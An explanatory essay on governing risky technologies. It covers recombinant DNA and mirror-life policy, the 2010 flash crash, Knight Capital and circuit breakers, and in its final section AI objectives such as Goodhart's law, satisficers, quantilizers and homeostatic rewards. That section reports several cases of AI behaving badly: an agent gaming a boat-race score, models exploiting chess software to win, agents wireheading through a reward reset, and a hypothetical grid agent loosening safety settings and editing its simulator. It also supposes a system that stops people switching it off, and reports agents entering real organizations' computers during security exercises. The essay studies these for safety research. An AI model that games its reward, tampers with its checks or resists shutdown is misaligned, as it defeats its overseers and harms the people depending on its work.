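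Perhaps the feared harm was never real. Watson came to regret signing the letter, and Talbot concluded in 1983 that scientists had at first overestimated the hazards. The caution also hindered research. In 1978 a Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert had to take its human insulin experiments to a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, a British military site, where contamination left the team with a rat gene instead of a human one. Genentech made human insulin first, using a gene that chemists had synthesized, which the rules treated more leniently than the same gene from a human cell.

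Millions of clones without any known harm suggest that the average risk per clone was tiny, but they do not fully settle whether the rules were necessary. Researchers made the early clones under containment and avoided the experiments that looked most dangerous, so the record is weak evidence of what would have happened without rules. For the same reason, nobody can say that the guidelines measurably reduced harm. The guidelines do show that rule-makers can act before harm occurs and loosen the rules when the evidence changes.

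### Mirror life

Biologists now face a similar decision about mirror life, organisms that nobody has built yet. Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Living things almost always use only one form of each. Their DNA, for example, is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form throughout. Its molecules would work normally with one another but fit badly with those of other living things.

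In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that a mirror bacterium could be catastrophic. Immune systems might miss it because they recognize germs largely by the shape of their molecules. The viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might not be able to attack it, and many antibiotics might fail. It could still feed on simple nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form. The essay *biological risk from the mirror world* points out that the scientists asked people not to make mirror bacteria even as an experiment, however tight the biosecurity. This is a big change from Asilomar, where scientists hoped containment would let most of the work continue.

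BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) also includes an interview with a skeptic, biochemist David Perrin of the University of British Columbia. He notes that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. Several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness, and chemists could probably make mirror versions of others. He expects mirror organisms to be much less dangerous than drug-resistant germs. According to Ireland's *Danger in the mirror* (2026), computer simulations suggest instead that few existing antibiotics would work, but the evidence about immunity is less certain.

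There is probably still time to find out. Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that the first mirror organism is perhaps 10 to 30 years away. Nobody can yet build even an ordinary cell from scratch. But the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned in March 2026 that laboratories had already made several basic parts of a mirror organism, including enzymes that copy mirror DNA or RNA, and that progress could let more people attempt a whole one.

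The conditions resemble those of 1974 in some ways. No group is known to be trying to build a mirror cell, and mirror bacteria have little commercial value. Some signatories of the warning had once pursued that goal, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe now agree that nobody should make mirror bacteria. But the field's funding comes from several countries. As late as 2019, the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a project that aimed to build mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders supported related work.

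The parts of a mirror cell are also useful on their own. Mirror proteins may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The hardest argument is therefore over the mirror ribosome, a large molecular machine that would assemble these proteins cheaply. A mirror cell would also need one. Sebastian Oehm, who runs a company that works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that the limit should be set well before the final dangerous step, so that someone who crosses it slightly does not put the world at risk.

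Scientists and funders have mostly acted through statements so far. Participants at a 2025 meeting held in the spirit of Asilomar signed a statement opposing mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. A UNESCO ethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. Several American funders have promised not to pay for attempts to create mirror life, while Britain's research funding agency has only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse. As of February 2026, Ireland saw no sign of a moratorium from the major scientific bodies.

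The US government went further in July 2026. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for creating mirror organisms and for research that makes germs more dangerous. A scientist who fails to recognize and report such work can lose federal life science funding for up to five years. Like the NIH guidelines of 1976, the policy works mainly through grants, and it states that stopping privately funded work will take a new law. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed instructions. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the policy, states that no government had banned mirror life by law as of September 2026. It also describes complaints that the wording is vague and that agencies have kept 40 projects on hold since 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis.

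Some proposals go beyond grants. Governments could ban mirror cells through the Biological Weapons Convention or stop DNA suppliers from selling stretches of mirror DNA long enough to resemble a whole genome. The Carnegie Endowment recommends starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises, which could prepare the way for regulation.

In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) doubt that governments can adapt as they go, because there may be few warning signs and containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They want the United States to work openly with China and promise never to build mirror life, even if it suspects others of trying, because secrecy could start a race. Researchers can study the danger without making the organism. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British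 policy group, is offering grants to scientists who will test how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would still work.

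## Automated trading and circuit breakers

Stock markets leave much less time to think than gene splicing did in 1974, when worried biologists put off their experiments for months to study the risks. Trading programs buy and sell in thousandths of a second, and a faulty one can lose a fortune before anyone works out what is wrong. Exchanges therefore use automatic pauses, called circuit breakers, which stop trading for a few seconds to the rest of the day. American exchanges adopted a new kind about five weeks after the "flash crash" of May 2010 and then spent years revising it. China suspended its market-wide breaker in January 2016 after four days because it seemed to make a panic worse.

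### Trading faster than people can watch

In the early 1990s, people still arranged most American stock trades on exchange floors or by telephone. In 1998 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, let electronic exchanges compete with the traditional ones. Trading became cheaper, and daily volume rose from about 3 billion shares in 2003 to nearly 10 billion by the end of the decade. Trading also spread across as many as 50 venues, most of them fully electronic.

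Large investors now use execution algorithms, programs that split a big order into many small ones so that it disturbs the price less. High-frequency traders use programs to buy and sell within fractions of a second, earning a tiny amount on each trade and trying to own very little at any moment. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to a flash of light, so nobody can approve such trades one by one. Supervisors have to set limits in advance and rely on software to apply them.

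### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in share prices. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. The *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* presents joint findings on the sale by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The company had set its algorithm to sell at 9 percent of the volume traded over the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same number of contracts, made partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time, had taken the company more than five hours.

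High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts at first, but they did not want to keep them and soon began selling too, largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. This reselling counted as volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute, and the algorithm starts by selling 900. If the buyers keep those contracts, total volume rises to 10,900, and the algorithm sells 981 in the next minute. But if each contract changes hands 16 times within the minute, the 900 contracts add 14,400 to the volume. The total reaches 24,400, and the algorithm then sells 2,196.

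| Times each contract changes hands | Sold in minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Minute 5 | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 981 | 988 | 989 | 989 | 76 minutes |
| 6 | 900 | 1,386 | 1,648 | 1,790 | 1,867 | 40 minutes |
| 16 | 900 | 2,196 | 4,062 | 6,750 | 10,619 | 8 minutes |

If each contract changes hands m times, the number sold each minute is 900 plus 0.09m times the number sold the minute before. Sales per minute level off if m is below about 11, but above that 0.09m is greater than 1, and they keep growing until the order runs out.

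The 9 percent target limited the algorithm's share of trading, but not how many contracts it sold per minute or how low a price it accepted. A ceiling of 1,500 contracts a minute would have spread the sale over at least 50 minutes, no matter how much others traded. A minimum price would have made the algorithm wait for buyers willing to pay it. Choosing which quantity to limit is also a problem for theories of limited optimization in AI.

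### Five seconds in Chicago

By 2:45 p.m. the standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of their value that morning. In one half-second, sales of about 1,100 contracts pushed the price down by more than 1 percent. Then, at 2:45:28, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading for five seconds.

The exchange had built this safeguard for stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. One sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not complete a trade, according to IFM (2011), a financial education institute. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover when trading resumed, even though the algorithm kept selling for about six more minutes. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, urged regulators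 to require similar pauses in the stock markets.

Individual stocks had no such pause. Many trading firms had set their own programs to stop after an unusually large price move, which was prudent for each firm. But the same fall triggered many of these stops at once, a common-cause failure that left some stocks with almost no buyers. Some sell orders were then filled against "stub quotes", placeholder bids as low as a penny that nobody had expected to use. Exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made at prices that differed by at least 60 percent from those a few minutes earlier.

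The stock market's existing circuit breaker did not help either. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell about 9 percent, but the breaker required a 10 percent fall. Even a 10 percent fall would not have triggered it, because that threshold stopped applying at 2:30 p.m.

The seller, Waddell & Reed, disputed its share of the blame. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the company said its 75,000 contracts were only about 1 percent of the 5.7 million traded that day and that the market could normally absorb such a sale easily. The daily total is a poor comparison, because the company sold its contracts in about 20 minutes. But the sale did not cause the crash alone. Investors were already nervous about Greek debt, and high-frequency traders made the fall worse by trading as they did every day. In 2016 a London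 trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to charges that included placing large E-mini orders he meant to cancel, which gave a false impression of how many people wanted to sell. He had also done this on May 6. The official findings of 2010 did not mention him, and researchers still disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash.

### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block mistaken orders and orders that would take the firm past a preset financial limit. The chief executive must certify these controls every year. About a year after the rule took effect, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had the kind of accident the rule was meant to prevent.

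The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the trouble to Power Peg, code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and counted the shares traded so that it would stop when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the system, which left Power Peg unable to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the code.

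In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was due to start on August 1. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers that sent out orders but missed the eighth, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the work.

From about 8 a.m. on August 1, Knight's systems sent its staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began to process 212 small customer orders and kept buying and selling long after it had filled them. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of stocks it did not own. It lost more than $460 million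 on these positions.

Many of the trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Senior staff could see the position growing on a monitoring screen. The screen did not show the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for this server. Its engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off Power Peg on those servers too.

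Knight paid the SEC a $12 million penalty in the agency's first case under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). The firm's own loss was 38 times as large, so it had plenty of financial reason to be careful. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data to quote real prices and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could fail in similar ways. When its compliance staff reviewed the new rule, they mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order system itself malfunctioned. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the disaster.

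### Price bands, tested as a pilot

The first safeguard after the flash crash was a six-month trial that stopped trading in any S&P 500 stock for five minutes if its price rose or fell by 10 percent within five minutes (Gordon, 2010, *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 ‘flash crash’*). About 30 S&P 500 stocks had fallen that far on May 6.

This rule came quickly because conditions were unusually favorable. The damage was obvious within minutes, and the SEC could approve new exchange rules without waiting for Congress. Exchanges and brokers also had reason to want a remedy, since investors trade less when they do not trust prices.

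But these breakers stopped trading only after the price had moved too far, whereas price bands prevent the bad trades. Software averages a stock's price over the previous five minutes and blocks trades too far from that average, typically 5 percent for large companies and 10 percent for most smaller ones. If the average is $100 and the band is 5 percent, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. If the market stays stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. More than 90 percent of the time, the market gets unstuck within five seconds.

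The SEC approved the bands in 2012 as a pilot, which began in April 2013. Over the next six years the exchanges amended the plan fourteen times and extended the pilot six times, according to the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019). Some changes corrected design errors. For example, when a stock opened without any trades, the software could start from a misleading price and pause trading needlessly. The exchanges changed how it chose the starting price, and the number of pauses dropped sharply.

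Trading pauses showed another weakness on the morning of August 24, 2015, when stocks and funds reopened at poor prices, hit their price bands again and stopped again. Since November 2017, trading in a paused stock has resumed only after an auction on its main exchange. If buyers and sellers cannot agree, the exchange extends the auction and gradually allows a wider range of prices.

The evidence for the bands is fairly good, though much of it comes from the exchanges that run them. SEC economists found signs that the bands reduced extreme, short-lived price swings more than the earlier breakers had, but the result depended on the method they used. Another analysis found more pauses and canceled trades in smaller stocks, but it covered the years before the exchanges corrected the starting price.

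Wide bands let people trade at absurd prices, but narrow ones interrupt trading when a stock has good reason to move. The bands used to be twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day, and many pauses came just after they narrowed at 9:45 a.m. The exchanges proposed using the normal width from the opening. Their data suggested that this could quadruple the number of times ordinary stocks hit their bands in those 15 minutes, but they expected traders to adjust their offers. The SEC accepted the proposal in April 2019 on the understanding that the exchanges would later report whether traders had done so.

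The same order made the plan permanent but required quarterly and annual public reports. This may be a better safeguard against outdated rules than a sunset clause, because the exchanges must publish evidence even if nobody proposes a change. An association of investment funds still complained that the committee in charge consisted only of exchanges and the brokers' own regulator, and asked for seats for investors and brokers.

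### Market-wide halts and March 2020

Market-wide breakers are older. On October 19, 1987, the Dow fell 22.6 percent, and a year later the exchanges agreed to stop all trading for an hour if it fell 250 points, which was then 12 percent. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a much smaller percentage, and the exchanges did not raise the threshold enough. The first halt came on October 27, 1997, after a fall of 350 points. This was only 4.5 percent, a loss the Dow had reached on 11 earlier days since 1945. The market reopened half an hour later, dropped another 200 points and closed for the day.

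The exchanges switched to percentage thresholds in 1998 and lowered them after the flash crash. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent. If it reaches 20 percent, the market closes for the day.

Investors' fears about Covid-19 set off the 7 percent halt four times in March 2020. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group (2021), made up of exchanges, a fund manager, a bank and trading firms, reviewed the results.

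| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | At the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The halt mechanism worked. Trading in more than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped on time, and every stock in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Prices were less volatile after trading resumed. The working group concluded that this volatility was close to January's, but its own charts show that this was largely true only of exchange-traded funds. For other shares, volatility fell to roughly what was normal for that turbulent spring.

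The Chicago exchange still relied on people, who learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped its futures by hand about a minute later, after some 4,400 more contracts had traded. The exchange later changed its rules so that futures reopen five minutes before stocks, which gives stock traders some idea of the right price.

The working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, and recommended making the rules permanent, which the SEC did in 2022. But the group's members were judging a system they ran or used, and nobody knows what would have happened without the halts. Hui Chen, a finance professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, saw no obvious signs that the market had stopped working, and told Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that it would probably have been fine without the halts.

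Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, as prices adjusted to overnight news. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, a list of proposals from the trading firm Optiver, suggests measuring the fall from the day's opening prices instead of the previous close. This would prevent most early halts, but it would also allow a much larger total fall before trading stopped. The working group preferred to keep the existing rule.

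### China's four-day experiment

Chinese regulators drafted a market-wide circuit breaker in September 2015, after stock prices fell steeply that summer. It took effect on January 4, 2016. A 5 percent move in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move closed the market for the day.

The index fell 5 percent on the first afternoon, and trading stopped at about 1:13 p.m., according to the CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016). Soon after trading resumed, the loss reached 7 percent and the market closed. On January 7, the index was down 5 percent at 9:42 a.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and the loss reached 7 percent in about two minutes. The Shanghai market closed for the day at 9:58, after less than 15 minutes of actual trading, according to HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016).

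The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. According to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), its spokesman said that the breaker was not the main cause of the slump but that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect." Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker* mentions other reasons investors had to sell that week, such as a sharp fall in the yuan, weak manufacturing figures and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. The regulator also blamed the breaker for a "magnet effect", in which investors rush to sell before an expected halt and so trigger it.

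### The magnet effect

Suppose the market has fallen 4.5 percent and trading will stop if the fall reaches 5 percent. An investor who needs cash today may accept a poor price now rather than risk being unable to sell at all. Other investors can see the same danger, so they sell too, and the market reaches the 5 percent limit sooner.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model of this behavior and compared otherwise identical markets with and without a breaker. A halt forces investors to keep their shares whatever news arrives, which makes the shares riskier to own. As the halt gets closer, existing owners want to sell, and the price has to drop further to attract buyers. Volatility therefore rises faster and faster near the threshold. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, another theoretical paper, finds the same pull toward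 the threshold, but a weaker one when the halt is triggered by volatility instead of price.

Chen and his colleagues then looked at E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached the circuit breaker threshold, volatility and trading volume rose, and sharp falls became more likely, as the model predicted. This supports the theory but does not prove it, because a market usually nears a 7 percent loss right after terrible news, which would make prices volatile anyway.

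Evidence from China supports the same conclusion. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examines a small group of stocks that rose to their individual daily price limits during the collapse. By one measure, the pull of those limits was six times as strong when the index came within 3 percent of the market-wide threshold. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilize the market and delayed its adjustment to a realistic price.

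The American halts of 2020 provide the main evidence against the effect. The WFE, an association of exchanges, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts instead of rushing to sell. The working group noted that the S&P 500 fell 6.07 percent on March 11 without reaching the 7 percent threshold, and 12.18 percent on March 16 without reaching the 13 percent threshold. It saw no evidence that either threshold had pulled prices down. But the first halt on March 16 came one second after the opening, so traders had no time to rush. March 18 was the only day the market drifted down toward 7 percent over a couple of hours, and one day is not enough to settle the question.

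Both sets of findings may be right, because China's rules gave investors more reason to hurry. After the first halt in China, a further fall of 2 percentage points closed the market for the day, whereas in the United States it would have taken another 13. Chen also argues that a threshold should depend on how much a market normally moves. In the first three weeks of February 2020, the S&P 500 moved by an average of 0.7 percent a day, so a 7 percent fall was ten times the usual move. In the first week of March the average was 3.3 percent, so the same fall was only about twice the usual move.

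### When a pause calms a market

Traders who see a halt coming may try to sell before it starts, which can hasten the fall that the halt is meant to stop. A short pause, such as the five-second stop in Chicago, gives them little reason to rush, whereas an investor caught by the Chinese breaker might have had to wait until the next day to sell.

Stopping one firm's program has even fewer drawbacks. If Knight's server had shut itself down after losing $2 million, everyone else could have gone on trading, and no other investor would have had a reason to panic. Firms can therefore set tighter limits on their own programs than would work for the whole market. But these limits can still do damage if they all respond to the same signal, as they did in May 2010.

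Whether a pause helps also depends on why prices are falling. In the flash crash, buyers existed but needed a few seconds to arrive, and the pause gave them that time. A pause cannot remove bad news about a pandemic or a currency. More news arrives while the market is closed, and investors who cannot sell become more anxious to do so when trading resumes.

Chen wants regulators to consider direct signs that a market has stopped working, not just how far prices have dropped. A rule based on the supply of offers to buy would probably have stopped the E-mini market earlier on May 6, 2010, when those offers had almost disappeared, and might have let trading continue on March 18, 2020, when they had not. But traders can withdraw their offers instantly and at no cost, so a firm that wanted a halt could help cause one.

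## AI systems with bounded objectives

During the flash crash, a selling program kept selling at its target rate of 9 percent of trading volume while prices collapsed, because its users had set no limit on price. AI researchers worry about the same fault in systems that can choose their own methods. They have proposed limits on how much such a system seeks, how hard it pursues a goal and which means it may use. Some of these limits come with mathematical guarantees, but only under conditions that are hard to meet. Even a goal that looks small can lead to harm. In 2026, AI agents working on narrow security exercises entered the computers of real organizations.

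### Goodhart's law

If a call center pays its staff for each call they finish, the staff will soon start hanging up on difficult customers. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, describes this pattern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The number of finished calls was a fair sign of good service until the staff had a reason to raise it without serving customers well.

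AI developers face this problem because they cannot write down everything people care about. Instead, they train a system on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, describe an AI that earned points at checkpoints in a boat-racing game and learned to circle forever collecting points instead of finishing the race. Later models, told to beat a strong chess program, often exploited flaws in the game software to record a win.

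A more thorough search makes such results more likely. Suppose an AI system plans parcel deliveries, and one plan in 1,000 gets a very high score through a fault in the scoring, such as marking parcels as delivered before they leave the warehouse. A system that compares 10 plans and picks the one with the best score has about a 1 percent chance of choosing such a plan. With the same fault, the chance rises to about 10 percent for 100 plans, 63 percent for 1,000, and over 99 percent for 5,000.

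Maier and colleagues use recent mathematical work to explain when more searching does harm. They treat the proxy score as the true value plus an error. If huge errors are rarer than huge true values, the top-scoring plans are mostly good, and searching harder helps. If huge errors are more common, plans with huge errors get most of the top scores, so searching harder stops helping, and in the worst case the true value falls without limit. Mathematicians have proved this only for certain families of probability distributions. Maier and colleagues still consider the bad case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy omits so many things people value that the error can grow in many directions.

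### Satisficers

In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon argued that people often stop looking once they find an option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. An AI system could do the same. If it were told to have 1,000 blankets in a warehouse by Friday, it would have no reason to acquire a million.

An AI system with a bounded objective, such as having a fixed number of blankets in stock by Friday, may still take extreme steps to make success more certain. An ordinary order might give a 99 percent chance of having the blankets on time. If the system maximizes that chance, it will place a second order, then hire guards for the stock, then recount the blankets repeatedly, then stop anyone from switching it off before Friday. Each step raises the chance by less than the one before, but the system has no reason to stop because its goal limits the number of blankets and not the effort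 spent making sure of them.

The designer could instead tell the system to accept any plan with at least a 99 percent chance of success. The system would then have no reason to prefer the extreme plan, but that plan would still qualify. The system's choice among the qualifying plans would depend on the order in which it considered them.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea to large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes one quality of an answer, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above a minimum. To check whether a minimum would be enough, the researchers first had a small language model answer test questions and a second program score the answers for harmlessness from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90 percent of the answers scoring −12 or better to be harmless, so raising a score from −12 toward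 0 would gain little.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, SITAlign samples ten likely next tokens and estimates how the complete answer would score on every quality if it continued with each one. It then makes the tokens that lead to helpful answers more likely, and gives harmlessness extra weight when the answer might fall below the minimum. This doesn't require retraining the model, so different users could have different minimums.

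SITAlign beat a rival method by 22.3 percent on helpfulness while meeting its minimum for harmlessness. The rival method, which maximizes a weighted mix of helpfulness and harmlessness, gave more harmless answers. Raising SITAlign's minimum made its answers less helpful, and beyond a certain point it hardly made them more harmless.

These results are useful for chatbots but provide little evidence about the warehouse. The minimum applies to an average over possible continuations, so a single answer can fall below it. The researchers used GPT-4 to judge the results and also recommend it for choosing the minimum, so a blind spot in GPT-4 could affect both. SITAlign still maximizes helpfulness, with a penalty for moving far from the original model's behavior. The researchers leave for later work whether satisficing prevents the damage from optimizing a proxy too strongly.

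### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, proposed the quantilizer, a system that never strays too far from what people ordinarily do. It starts with a list of ordinary actions and the probability that a person would take each one. It ranks the actions by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of these at random, in proportion to the original probabilities. With q at 1 percent, its typical choice scores about as high as a person's best out of a hundred.

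Taylor's guarantee limits the harm that the proxy leaves out. Let p(a) be the probability that a person takes action a, and let c(a) be the hidden cost of that action, which is never negative. The expected cost of ordinary behavior is

C = sum of p(a) × c(a) over all actions

The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q. To make their probabilities add up to 1, the quantilizer divides each of them by q. Its expected cost is therefore

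sum of (p(a) / q) × c(a) over the kept actions ≤ C / q

The inequality holds because the kept actions are only part of the list, and the discarded ones cannot have negative costs. A quantilizer with q at 1 percent can be at most 100 times as costly as ordinary behavior. The method's main attraction is that nobody has to know what the hidden costs are.

If people cause a disaster once in a million choices, a quantilizer with q set to 1 percent causes one no more than once in 10,000. But that risk adds up over many choices.

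| Fraction kept (q) | Highest risk in one choice | Highest risk over 1,000 independent choices |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (ordinary behavior) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | About 10% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |
| 0.0001% | Certain | Certain |

The actual risk reaches these limits only if every disastrous action is among the highest-scoring actions. Goodhart's law gives some reason to fear that many are.

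The table also leaves out disasters that take several steps. Suppose a disaster requires three steps, each of which people take one time in 100, so that ordinary behavior leads to it one time in a million. If each of those steps has the highest score, a quantilizer that keeps the top 1 percent at every step will take all three every time. Ranking whole three-step plans and choosing once would be safer, because the risk would then be at most one in 10,000.

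A quantilizer will still pick harmful actions if they are the only ones on its list with high scores, though never more than 1/q times as often as people do. It is of little use for tasks that people cannot do. If one ordinary research plan in a billion would cure a disease, q would have to be about a billionth to find that plan reliably, and a limit of a billion times the human rate of harmful actions would be worthless. The method suits tasks that people already do fairly safely and want to do somewhat better.

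### Homeostatic rewards

The body keeps its temperature and blood sugar near a set level, a process called homeostasis. A homeostatic reward works in a similar way, paying an AI system only for reducing a need. If an artificial hunger starts at 10, falls to 6, rises to 8 and then falls to 0, the rewards are 4, −2 and 8, which add up to 10. Written out, the total is

(10 − 6) + (6 − 8) + (8 − 0) = 10 − 0

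Each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so the total equals the need at the start minus the need at the end. Since a need cannot fall below zero, the total cannot exceed the need at the start. A system would therefore gain nothing by increasing its own need so that it could reduce it again.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether such a cap makes cheating pointless, using two small computer games. In the first, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It earned up to about 1 point for this, and less if it was slow. It also had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Relieving them could earn at most 0.75 points in total. Metoyer then added an action that reset all three needs to zero without penalty. Using it is a form of wireheading, in which a system tampers with its own reward signal.

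The reset cut the number of training runs that learned to solve the first game from 71 of 80 to 2. In the second game, it cut the number from 20 of 20 to none.

Solving the task was still the best strategy under the cap. An agent that ignored the task could earn at most 0.75 points, while one that pressed the reset once or twice and then solved the task could earn at least 1.46 in every layout that Metoyer checked. But a standard learning algorithm did not find this strategy. The agents acted almost at random and still collected 93 to 96 percent of the capped reward. Metoyer suspects that random pressing kept the agents' needs so low that they learned little from the rare reward for reaching the goal, but has not tested this.

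In the main version of the first game, the extra reward lowered the success rate when agents could use the reset. With no needs, 11 of 20 runs solved the task. With needs but no reset, all 20 did, and with both, only 1 did. A penalty of 0.01 points per press of the reset raised this to 3 of 20. With a penalty of 0.1 points, all 20 runs succeeded, although the agents learned more slowly than those without a reset. This surprised Metoyer, who had predicted that a penalty of 0.1 would be too small.

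The experiment used one learning algorithm and two simple games, so it cannot show how often larger systems would fail this way. But it shows that limiting the total reward is not enough if the system can reach its reward signal. A limit also does not solve the satisficer's problem, because a system that has met its needs can still take extreme steps to keep them met.

### How much optimization is safe

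In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable system to make its goal safe. They study fixed goals, such as curing a disease, that depend only on outcomes and not on the actions that lead to them. Nobody has to know the method in advance, which makes these goals both attractive and dangerous.

A robot that moves at random will soon fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with a random goal would rearrange the world to suit it, probably with terrible results. Marklund and colleagues place their threshold for a catastrophe between these two outcomes, so in their model the danger comes from competence rather than incompetence.

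Their main theorem gives a minimum for the amount of information, in bits, that a safe goal must contain about what people want:

bits needed ≥ K / p

K grows with the difficulty of picking out a safe outcome. The other term, p, is the highest chance that a capable system could bring about any one outcome, assessed before anyone knows what circumstances it will face. A single safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designer needs a list of roughly 1/p alternatives.

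Suppose the ideal result is worth 1, anything below 0.5 is a catastrophe, and a system with a random goal reliably achieves only 0.001. K is then about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designer must supply at least 4 billion bits, or about 500 megabytes, of pure information about human preferences. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic figures to be far higher. In their example, a coding agent runs the software for a power grid, and its designers reward it for keeping outages low and passing safety simulations. It can reduce outages by loosening the settings that shut equipment down to protect it, and it can pass the simulations by changing the simulator. The designers could forbid both tricks but could not list every other trick in advance. Marklund and colleagues guess that describing a single outcome for such an agent might take terabytes, and that the designers might need to describe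 millions or billions of outcomes.

The theorem assumes that a system can't infer anything about the value of one outcome from the value of another. This is unrealistic, since a system that learns that one blackout is bad should be able to guess that others are too. A second version of the theorem groups similar outcomes, and Marklund and colleagues argue that this would not lower the minimum much. Their argument depends on each group being about as hard to reach as a single outcome. If people's preferences fell into a few broad groups, such as "the grid works and nobody gets hurt," a capable system could almost always reach a good one, and the minimum would shrink to a few bits.

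Their other main result, Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. They add a penalty that grows as the system moves away from a set of harmless default behaviors. Under mild conditions, some proxy pursued with some level of effort does better than the defaults, however little information the designer provides. Pursuing even a crude proxy lightly can pick out the better defaults, while pursuing it with full effort would end in catastrophe. The theorem proves that a right amount of effort exists but gives no method for finding it.

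Developers of language models often use a similar penalty to keep a model close to its earlier behavior during training. The penalty gives a weaker guarantee than a quantilizer because it limits the average change in behavior rather than the probability of each action. In the usual formula, the penalty for moving from ordinary behavior to an action that people take once in a million times is about 14 points, no matter how harmful the action is, so a larger proxy reward would outweigh it. A quantilizer with q at 1 percent would take that action at most once in 10,000 choices, no matter how large the reward.

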